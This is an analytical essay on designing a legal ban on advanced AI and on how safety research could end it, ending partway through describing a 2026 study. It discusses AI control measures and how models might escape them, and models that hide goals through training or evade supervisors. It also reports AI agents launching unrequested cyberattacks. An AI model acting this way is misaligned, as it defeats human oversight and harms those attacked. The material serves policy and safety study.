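# Designing a ban on advanced AI research so that safety research can end it

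## What a ban on advanced AI is and what an exit plan adds

A ban on advanced AI, also called a moratorium, is a legally binding halt on developing AI systems beyond a stated level. It can last for a fixed time, until certain conditions hold, or indefinitely. A "pause" usually means a weaker halt that is voluntary or short. Most people who propose a ban fear that developers will soon build systems that nobody can control, and that a mistake then could be irreversible and even cause human extinction.

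A ban delays a technology, but delay alone does not make the technology safer. If a ban postpones a dangerous system by ten years and nobody learns anything relevant in that time, the world gains ten years of ordinary life, which has value, but developers then face the same danger with the same odds. A ban therefore needs useful work to happen while it lasts, unless its supporters want the delay itself, either because they think nobody should ever build the technology or because they want society to have longer to adapt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tests any slowdown by asking "what would you do with the extra time?"

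An exit plan sets out what would end the ban, what work would bring that about, and who would decide that the work was done. In most versions the work is a safety project, meaning organised research that the ban permits and that aims to make it safe to build more capable AI.

Four terms come up in nearly every proposal. *Alignment* means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. It is hard because an automated training process sets a modern system's billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can yet read the system's goals off those numbers or edit a goal into them with confidence. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Capabilities research* makes AI systems more able rather than safer, though a single result can do both. *Compute* is the computing power for training and running AI. Developers often count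 it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and legislators like it because they can write it into a law as a number.

### The main proposals since 2023

The first widely known call for a halt had a time limit. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), which has 31,810 signatures, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit and strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But the letter did not tie the end of the pause to their quality, so a laboratory could have resumed training after six months even if the protocols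 were unfinished.

No such pause followed. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about aligning stronger ones. He says researchers can learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, and believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment. Amodei runs a company that any ban would bind, and he opposes a ban. His point about timing still holds for people who favour one, since the same number of months is more useful when researchers have something informative to study.

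The Statement on Superintelligence of autumn 2025, which the Future of Life Institute also organised, sets conditions for ending a ban, whereas the 2023 letter set a time limit. In one sentence, its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The institute's website dates the text 22 September 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported it on 22 October. The political strategist Steve Bannon also signed. Soon afterwards, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and polling in which about two in three US adults opposed creating superintelligence at least until someone proves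 it safe and controllable. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures.

The Statement's phrase "not lifted before" makes consensus and public support necessary for ending the prohibition but not sufficient, so no authority would ever have a duty to end it. The wording also leaves open who would measure a consensus and who would do the research needed to form one. Critics such as the policy writer Dean Ball complained at the time that the signatories had given no detail on how to implement a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus motivates people to work out the details, as the Center for AI Safety recounts. That is a fair defence of the Statement as a petition, but the Statement is still not something a legislature could enact.

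In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. The researchers estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is below what developers had already used. People could keep using existing models. States would track AI chips and restrict some research.

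Scher and colleagues also estimate how much time different halts would gain. If the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the halt on others, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. They want a global halt that could last decades. They concede that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they prefer a longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can shorten the halt if the problem turns out to be easier than feared. They would also use the time to work on problems outside alignment research, such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power.

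In July 2026, the forecasters of the AI Futures Project recommended a different approach in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In its main version, Plan A, AI still advances in controlled steps. The alternative, Plan S, is a full halt.

The most concrete legislative text is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced as companion bills in the US Congress in September 2026. It combines two halts. One is a permanent prohibition on developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Their summary defines superintelligence as any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which is a much lower threshold than the word usually implies.

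The other halt is a pause on "advanced" AI until a new federal agency is running, with rules and review processes in place. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's ceiling, and the agency's head would adjust the figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (train further) such a system. Alignment researchers routinely modify and fine-tune models, so a clause like this, read literally, would stop some of the work that might make later systems safe.

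### How the proposals would end

The proposals fall into five variants, which differ in what brings the halt to a close.

| Variant | What ends it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term pause | A date | The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute, with six months as a minimum |
| Conditional ban | A stated condition comes true | The Statement on Superintelligence; the pause on advanced AI in the bill by Sanders and Casar |
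| Indefinite ban with an exit plan | A named body finds that specified work has succeeded | The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes nearest, with the details left open |
| Indefinite ban without an exit plan | Nothing in particular; a later political decision | No major proposal openly takes this form |
| Permanent ban | Nothing; its authors intend it to stay | The prohibition on superintelligence in the bill by Sanders and Casar |

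The boundaries between these kinds of ban are less firm than they look in a table. A conditional ban becomes an indefinite ban with no exit plan if nobody does the work its condition requires. This could happen with the Statement, which names two conditions but doesn't assign anyone to do the research or judge whether the conditions are met. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill has the opposite weakness. Its condition is administrative, so the pause can end once the agency has its staff and rules, even if alignment research has made no progress, unless the agency writes such progress into the rules. A ban intended to be permanent can also end, since a later Congress can repeal any statute.

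MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, falls between two rows of the table. It lists conditions that might justify lifting the restrictions, such as years of successes in alignment research, and gives an executive council authority over the agreement. It does not fix the conditions or set out a research programme to meet them. This restraint is defensible because nobody yet knows what convincing evidence of safety will look like, and detailed terms written now might be more precise than current knowledge justifies. A standing council can judge the evidence once researchers produce it, but a ban that restricts AI research also restricts those researchers to some degree. An exit plan therefore has to provide for their research, even if it leaves the final standard open.

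Even firm supporters of a ban want it to end one day. On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt to frontier AI development because they think superintelligence would otherwise kill everyone. Yet on the site's page *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, they write that such a regime should not last forever. They think that holding humanity at its present level of competence forever would probably take draconian control of what people think and do, and that it would be a poor choice even if it did not.

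### Where the politics stood in late 2026

No binding ban on advanced AI appears to be in force anywhere as of early December 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported proposals in both the United States and the United Kingdom. The two Sanders–Casar bills are in committee, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, and at least one Democrat, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. President Trump, who can veto any bill Congress passes, has said that the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology,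 which he calls super intelligence.

The AI companies talk about pacing. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in his September essay. He said he had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek coordination with authoritarian states as far as they can verify it. His version of pacing does not halt training. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the administration and leading companies signed at the end of September, backs similar steps and is voluntary.

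On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for legislation to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because he argues that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are large and that it can be built safely. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, with an exception for safety work. Regulators could also block models that cross certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He would not call this a ban, but it amounts to a small conditional halt with a carve-out, an exception that lets a named activity continue.

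Advocates of a ban were unimpressed. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), an article in the progressive advocacy outlet Common Dreams, reports that Casar repeated his call to outlaw AI too powerful for humans to control. It also cites Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, who argue that regulating model by model will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become. Companies, they argue, would then carry on as before with official approval. This serious objection also applies to bans, because whoever lifts a ban has to make the same kind of judgment about the systems that come next.

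The United States and China have done little more than talk about AI. In September, the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks contains this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump also said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he replied that they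 had not gone into definitions, according to the Romanian outlet Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The United States also tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips the week of the summit. These talks are far from a treaty of the kind that MIRI drafted, and Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for it did not exist.

### What a designer has to decide

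Political will can change quickly after an accident, and legislators would then use whatever text was ready. Anyone drafting that text has to settle the following.

1. What would end the ban, and who would have the authority to say that it had happened?
2. Could a safety project actually deliver that ending, given the models and the people it would have to work with?
3. Which research does the ban forbid and which does it let continue, when the same result can make a system both safer and more capable?
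4. Who runs the safety project, who pays for it, and who gets access to the most capable systems?
5. When should the ban start, and what may go on growing while it lasts, such as the stock of chips or of unused algorithms?
6. How do governments keep the ban in force until the work is finished, against secret projects and against their own fading interest?
7. What evidence is enough to lift it, and should the restrictions go all at once or in steps?
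8. Would this particular ban, with the flaws it is likely to have once politicians have negotiated it, leave the world safer than no ban at all?

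## Choosing what would end the ban

The drafter of a ban on advanced AI has about five options for whether and how it ends. Human researchers could solve alignment using existing models. Governments could let AI advance in controlled steps and use each new generation for safety research. Biotechnology could produce people intelligent enough to solve alignment even if today's researchers can't. The drafter could also leave the decision to a governing body, or intend the ban to be permanent.

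The choice of what would end the ban affects how the ban should be written from the start. For instance, a ban on all large training runs would rule out the controlled steps, and a ban that expires after five years would end before the first genetically enhanced children were old enough to do safety research.

| Ending | Likely length of the ban | What the ban has to permit |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers solve alignment | Unknown, possibly decades | Close study and retraining of existing models |
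| AI advances in controlled steps and does much of the safety research | About ten years in Plan A, longer in Plan S | Larger and larger training runs in monitored data centres |
| People with enhanced intelligence solve alignment | Around three decades | Little AI research, but a large programme in biotechnology |
| A governing body decides later | Open | Enough research to keep the other endings available |
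| None, because the ban is permanent | As long as enforcement holds | No work towards stronger systems |

### Solving alignment with existing models

In this ending, AI remains as capable as it was when the ban began, and people do the safety research. They develop alignment methods and test them on existing models until they have good reason to expect the methods to work on far more capable ones. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher call such a moratorium a Halt. It would last until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk.

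The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is the fullest version. It would come into force in stages, and in the last stage, headed "Solving for ASI" (artificial superintelligence), the world would turn its spare capacity to alignment and to problems such as the misuse of AI. The researchers suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong alignment field that has been solving problems for years
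- a consensus that its methods work for superintelligence
- firm controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious AI development project under global monitoring

Nobody can say how long that would take, which is why the draft allows for decades.

Researchers would need permission to inspect, run and retrain existing models, and the draft permits some of this work. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, could run at half their rated speed for about two weeks before an experiment reached 10^22 FLOP and needed approval. Researchers could train existing models further with up to 10^23 FLOP, but American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run above 10^22, and researchers could use only techniques from an official whitelist. A new alignment method is often a new way of training a model, so officials would have to add it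 to the list before anyone could test it at that scale.

Methods that work on today's models might fail on stronger ones, and the ban would prevent anyone from finding out. Research on existing models could also make the ban harder to keep. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that a better understanding of current models might help people design AI deliberately rather than grow it through training. But they expect a partial understanding to come first, which would let people build much more efficient AI without being able to align it. That order is a guess, but a plausible one, because efficiency is far easier to measure than trustworthiness.

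### Advancing AI in controlled steps

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for using AI to make AI safe. The AI Futures Project recommends it but does not predict that governments will follow it. In the scenario, AI matches the best human experts in nearly every field about five years after the United States and China make a deal. Superintelligence follows about five years later, in 2040, once confidence in alignment is very high.

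Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments find nearly all the world's AI chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together, at the same rate, while companies keep training and selling models below it. When AI reaches top-expert level in the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising and the AIs work on alignment and most other problems. Alexander says this phase would take about ten years, but the scenario's dates leave only about five.

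At that point nobody would know whether the AIs were fully aligned, so the plan relies on control, meaning safeguards that stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries. The AIs would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Researchers would also read each model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers, and would build some misaligned models on purpose to see whether they could escape. Alexander admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan sets the ceiling below that level.

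*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the later stages, based on an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario. Researchers first make the top-expert AIs honest and cooperative, even if they cannot guarantee this in every situation. They then run vast numbers of these AIs as alignment researchers to develop systems that people can understand more reliably or even prove safe. If alignment remains unsolved, the halt at top-expert level can continue indefinitely, so the scenario's 2040 date is not a deadline.

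Supporters of Plan A accept the risks of more capable AI because they think waiting is dangerous too. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that the largest risk of going too slowly is that the deal will collapse. He also expects that each side could hide about 1.5 per cent of its chips, and that a secret project using them might succeed after a little over a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would make dangerous AI possible on ordinary university equipment, and the world would still face the threat of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without any help AI might give. He concludes that the work should be finished within a decade or two.

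Scher and colleagues say that automating alignment research might work if developers were far more careful than they are today, but that relying on it would be an irresponsible gamble. Early AIs may be unable to solve the hard problems quickly, while AIs capable enough to solve them would be more likely to cause a catastrophe. They also doubt that anyone could be justifiably confident that the early AIs were aligned or under control. Even if useful and controllable AI is possible, Plan A requires regulators to judge correctly each time the ceiling rises and every company to apply the safeguards properly for years, because a single serious mistake could be irreversible.

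Plan S avoids those early judgements by starting with a full halt. In the version that Plan A's supporters find most attractive, the halt lasts at least three to five years. Governments then let AI advance to top-expert level and eventually to superintelligence, much more slowly than in Plan A. During the halt, regulators have one simple rule to enforce, that nobody trains a more capable model. Some advocates also value the break in momentum, because after several years without new models, companies and governments might come to treat each training run as dangerous.

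The halt's disadvantage is greatest if the deal fails early. If it collapsed after three years, researchers under Plan S would have had three extra years but only the old models to work with. Under Plan A, they would have used better AIs as assistants and studied systems closer to the dangerous kind. But the race would also resume from a higher level of capability under Plan A, with less time left before superintelligence.

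Supporters of Plan A who take Plan S seriously accept that the halt is harder to get wrong, and that if the deal were very unlikely to fail, the two plans would be about equally good and Plan S might be better. Even then, they would want to reach superintelligence within roughly 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangers throughout.

The choice between the plans depends on how long an agreement can last and on whether top-expert AI can do useful alignment work before it becomes too dangerous to run. Whatever the answers, Plan S has the advantage that governments can switch from a halt to controlled steps a few years later, whereas they would find it hard to go back once they had allowed top-expert AI. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm in ordinary use, the rules have to cover running AI as well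 as training it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring.

### Making people more intelligent first

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the best plan they can think of is to delay superintelligence until biotechnology has made people much more intelligent, and to leave the move to superintelligence to those people. They would rather do this than rely on today's researchers or on AI. Scientists normally learn by trial and error, and they think a scientific community that works this way is badly suited to superintelligence, because the first serious error would be the last. They imagine researchers so accurate that they would never expect an engineering project to finish on time and within budget unless it was going to.

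They have also named uploading as a possible route. This means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as software, which could then work faster than a biological brain and perhaps be improved.

Enhancement is probably the slowest of these ways to end the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares give no timetable, but if doctors enhanced embryos in the first year of a ban, the oldest children would turn 25 about 26 years into it and would still have to master the field. A method that worked on adults would be quicker, but changing an adult brain is much harder than changing an embryo's genes. Uploading would avoid the wait, but no existing scanner can capture nearly enough detail.

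The ban would have to permit very little AI research in the meantime. The draft by Scher and colleagues encourages specialised AI for work such as drug discovery, so biologists could keep using it. Governments would need to fund and allow human enhancement, though many now prohibit heritable changes to an embryo's genes.

Even if the ban lasts long enough, enhancement might raise intelligence less than its supporters hope, or raise it without adding the caution the plan depends on. Some enhanced people might prefer building AI to aligning it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list much smarter humans among the upsets the world will have to cope with.

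An uploaded person running at enormous speed might also become overwhelmingly powerful, and even a kind one could make a terrible mistake. People are fairly safe to one another partly because no individual has that much power. Supporters reply that society could upload many different people and improve them slowly, so that nobody gains a decisive lead. But somebody would then have to enforce that limit on minds faster than their own, which is much like the problem the ban was meant to postpone.

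These are reasons not to depend on enhancement alone. A government can fund it under any kind of ban, and some supporters of Plan A would fall back on it if AI-assisted research failed. However, it needs to start early, because children take years to grow up and more funding cannot shorten that time.

### Why a permanent ban may not stay permanent

The drafters of a permanent ban don't have to decide when to lift it. Such a ban makes sense for people who think that nobody should ever build superintelligence, or that no evidence could ever show it to be safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a monitoring regime could not last forever, and they don't want it to. They think that, given enough time, researchers will probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or some rogue group will get round the ban.

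Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, the draft's monitoring threshold, in about eight and a half years. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to a factor of 1.2 a year, this would take about fifty years. Restrictions can therefore delay this by decades, but a permanent ban needs the improvement to stop almost completely, in every country and in every approach to AI. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

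A permanent ban also discourages people from preparing for its failure, because lawmakers who treat superintelligence as something that will never exist have little reason to fund research on making it safe. So even a ban meant to be permanent should let safety research continue.

### Whether MIRI's draft has an exit plan

Scher and colleagues leave the decision to a governing body. Supporters of slowing AI development disagree about whether that amounts to an exit plan, and critics who prefer Plan A say it doesn't. The draft restricts research on algorithms and prevents anyone from training stronger models, so in their view it slows the work that could end the halt. Besides time, alignment researchers need compute, money, talented colleagues and increasingly capable AI assistants, and they learn from experiments on the assistants themselves. If alignment can be solved within a few years,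 a ban that holds back this work could make the halt much longer than necessary. The critics accept that the world might need to stop for decades, but they don't think this is certain.

Defenders reply that a body with the power to change the rules is itself an exit plan. Once researchers can offer a credible safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), the body can examine it and relax the restrictions. Defenders say a detailed standard written now would be false precision. During the ban, safety researchers who could not continue without a large computing cluster could also apply to the body for one, and independent experts could check whether they needed it.

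The critics answer that once the body starts to approve new AI development, the world is following something like Plan A. Defenders largely agree. Both proposals first put AI chips under international control, and defenders think the proposals differ mainly in what the authorities do next. MIRI's leaders also want superintelligence to exist one day, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. The two sides still disagree about whether research on more capable AI should be a normal part of the halt or a rare exception to it.

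The draft supports each side on a different point. Scher and colleagues give the decision to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council can amend the agreement only if all its members agree, so either government could block a loosening of the rules. The agreement has no expiry date, but the council has to hold a review conference every three years. The head of the agreement's technical body can change the limits on training and research immediately when delay would create a security risk. In practice, this means officials could tighten the rules overnight, though such a change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

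Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to weaken it. But it also lets either country refuse to end the halt, even if the safety research has succeeded. A country would have a motive to refuse if it was behind when the halt began, or if it expected its rival to move faster once the halt ended. The halt could then last as long as the agreement did, without anyone having chosen a permanent ban.

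The draft says much less about who would do the work. Its technical body has divisions for tasks such as tracking chips, verifying how people use them and controlling research, but none for alignment research. Its head could create one. Another article instructs the body to lead research on better ways to monitor chips and requires member states to support it. The drafters were therefore willing to assign research when they thought the agreement depended on it, and they could add a similar clause for alignment.

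MIRI's draft names who would decide when to end the halt and suggests conditions for ending it, but leaves the safety research itself as an aim for a later stage. The argument about false precision does not justify leaving that research without an organiser or a budget, since governments can fund research before they know exactly what result will satisfy them.

### Banning first and choosing later

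Some advocates think that the lack of an exit plan should not delay a ban. They compare it to a house fire, in which people put out the flames before they discuss repairs or whether to keep living there. They add that the public should have a say in what happens after a halt, and that people will need time to learn enough about AI to take part. Another argument is political. People who agree that AI should stop may disagree about what it is for, so a movement that had to settle AI's purpose first might never achieve a ban.

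Opponents say that a halt without a plan is bad policy when businesses have already invested so much in AI, and that voters respond poorly to a campaign that only promises things will get worse more slowly. The comparison with a fire is also incomplete, because firefighters don't stop the owner from looking for a builder, whereas a ban on AI research can stop the work that the later decision depends on.

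The harm from postponing the choice depends on what the ban does in the meantime. For the first few years, the different routes need many of the same things. Researchers study existing models, governments learn to monitor chips, biologists work on enhancement, and nobody trains anything more capable. Plan S uses its opening halt in much this way. A legislature can safely put off setting the final test for lifting the ban and choosing between a slow return to AI development and a longer wait for enhanced researchers. The main drawback is losing the help that stronger AI might have given during those years. This loss matters most if the ban collapses soon afterwards.

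Delay does more damage to routes that take a long time to prepare. If governments wait ten years to start work on human enhancement, enhanced researchers will arrive ten years later than they could have, perhaps after the ban has failed. Alignment researchers who lose access to models will find other jobs, and their replacements will take years to train.

Some measures could close off a way of ending the ban without anyone deciding to. For example, some suggest strengthening a full halt by destroying existing AI chips and dismantling the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. The same delay would apply to a safety project that planned to advance AI in controlled steps. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips, mainly because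 people benefit from using existing AI, but this also keeps controlled advances possible.

Omissions can also last, especially when the rules are hard to change. If a treaty like MIRI's leaves out an exception for some kind of safety research, both governments have to agree to add it. An ordinary statute is easier to correct. The fine-tuning limits in the bill by Sanders and Casar would lapse when its pause ended, but the same limits in an indefinite ban could hold up alignment research for as long as the ban lasted.

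## Testing whether a safety project could deliver that ending

A ban gives a safety project time but usually deprives it of something, such as stronger models to study. Whether the project gains overall depends on what is holding alignment research back, and researchers disagree about that.

| What alignment research mostly lacks | What a ban does about it |
|---|---|
| Years of sequential thought | Supplies them for as long as it lasts |
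| Researchers | Can free people from capabilities research, if someone pays them to change field |
| More capable models to study | Prolongs the shortage, unless AI advances in controlled steps |
| AI labour | Stops the assistants from getting smarter, though the project can run more of them |
| A theory of how to aim an artificial mind at a goal | Gives people longer to find one, with no guarantee that they will |

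Several of these shortages probably exist at once. The dispute is about which one would still delay the work if governments fixed the others.

### Time and people

Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, argues that calendar time is the scarce resource. He imagines that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into pieces that take five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people are hired, because every step depends on the one before. If human-level AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal in this model, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, because it leaves only 24 years for the work that takes 25.

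The same arithmetic supports a ban. Suppose human-level AI would otherwise arrive in five years. By then, 180 people could have finished the parallel work, but only a fifth of the sequential work would be done. A ban that added 20 years would give both enough time to finish. With 25 years in total, the parallel work would need only 36 people, so in this model a ban could drive away four-fifths of the researchers and still succeed.

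Soares made up the numbers to illustrate the point, and he says his real view is more complicated. He thinks observing how current systems behave is mostly parallel work, since many people can do it at once, while theory is more sequential. He thinks that in the worst case, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished framework and are young enough to replace it, as he believes happened in quantum physics.

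Readers of the essay raised some good objections. One pointed out that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up greatly with large increases in funding, as it does in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large teams become useful once someone has worked out what to build. Another reader doubted that anyone can tell in advance which work is sequential, because researchers may need the results of the parallel work to find out.

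The model also assumes that the ban lasts. Some supporters of Plan A think an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or badly degrading within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, the agreement would have about an 18 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. People who think the bottleneck is sequential work therefore need a much more durable ban than people who think it is labour.

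Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment research is limited by labour, because it has far more promising directions than people to pursue them. They have an interest in saying so, since their article introduces AI agents meant to fill that gap, but the claim is plausible. By one rough guess, more than ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe. If a ban put the first group out of work and a tenth of them moved to safety, the safety field would roughly double. Those who moved would need salaries and retraining, which a ban would provide only if its drafters included them.

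### Whether alignment needs stronger models

In 2023, opponents of a pause argued that it would make alignment research worse, because alignment depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system exactly right on the first attempt, so engineers watch how it behaves, correct it and watch again. They said a pause would break this loop, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which developers could already align fairly well.

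The opponents also expected a pause to bring back the conditions alignment researchers worked under before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Those researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on, so they mostly did theory. MIRI led much of that work and later judged that its own efforts had failed. The opponents argued that under such conditions, plausible but false ideas become accepted because no experiment can refute them.

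The opponents argued partly that neural networks are unusually easy to correct. Developers can read and change every parameter, and the standard training method, gradient descent, adjusts all the parameters in whatever direction improves the model's score. The opponents inferred that training would almost certainly weaken a secret plan to harm people, because such a plan doesn't improve the score and gradient descent favours simple solutions. That inference is shaky because a model that intended to misbehave only after training could score just as well as an honest one, in which case improving the score would not require gradient descent to remove the plan.

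The argument from feedback is sounder, but it has weakened somewhat since 2023 because, as Amodei points out, researchers can learn much more from today's models. Supporters of a halt add that understanding lags far behind existing models, so a lack of models to study can't be holding the field back. Researchers could spend years learning to read the internal workings of current models, or training models with hidden goals and testing which methods expose those goals. The years before 2020 are also a poor guide to a ban today, because the field was tiny then and had no capable models.

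Supporters of Plan A take the argument further and suspect that findings transfer poorly from one stage of AI to the next. Suppose governments had halted AI before researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Safety researchers might have spent a decade on the older designs and then thrown most of the results away. On this view, a five-year slowdown that gave researchers the right systems to study could reduce the risk more than a ten-year halt at a low level of capability.

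The transformer example is fair, but a ban also affects which designs people invent. If it restricts research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would, the systems developers build afterwards may resemble the ones the project studied. An exit plan could even require developers to keep a design that the project understands and accept a safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of using a safer method. Plan A's supporters want a similar requirement for chains of thought. More efficient systems might reason in streams of numbers that nobody can read. Governments could forbid that and let companies make up the lost performance with more compute.

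Such rules would not address changes caused by greater capability. A larger model of the same design might recognise when people are testing it, or evade its supervisors in ways that a smaller one could not. A project confined to existing models can study early signs of these changes but can't observe the full problem.

### The comparison with alchemists

Yudkowsky and Soares think the field lacks the underlying science. In *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, a page on their book's website, they consider a worldwide ban that exempts only a joint research institute. They compare its staff to alchemists. An international team of alchemists is no better at turning lead into gold than one alchemist, and a plan that all of them endorse still won't work. They also doubt that the institute's managers could keep refusing dangerous proposals for decades.

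The objection is aimed at an institute that builds smarter and smarter AI. It has less force against a project that only studies existing models, because a failed experiment there wastes time and money but doesn't create anything more dangerous than what already exists.

Physicists eventually turned lead into gold, in minute quantities and with particle accelerators, once they understood the atomic nucleus. Better coordination would not have enabled alchemists to do it in 1600, because that understanding took centuries of experimenting, publishing and discarding theories. So the comparison is a good argument against giving an institute a deadline to produce aligned superintelligence, but it also suggests that a long ban should permit a lot of basic research.

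Plan A's supporters reply that alignment is very hard but solvable. Nobody has proved this, and some researchers argue that people could never control a system much more intelligent than themselves. If they are right, no safety project could justify lifting a ban. A project might still produce clear evidence that control is impossible, which would make a much longer halt easier to defend.

Alignment researchers have many tests of how a model behaves, but no reliable test of what it is trying to do. Optimists can point out that developers already know how to make models measurably more honest or less willing to help with crimes, but these improvements could be like the alchemists' success in making cheap metals look golden. The assay exposed the alchemists because it tests a metal's composition, regardless of its colour.

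### What AI agents can already do for alignment

Plan A's supporters think solving alignment well enough could require as much progress as people would make in hundreds or even thousands of years. If they are right, no plausible ban would last long enough for people to finish alone, and AI would have to do most of the research. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how much of this research AI can do now.

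Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to repair ten known faults in other models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's rules). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It could then look at all the agents' results and try again. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

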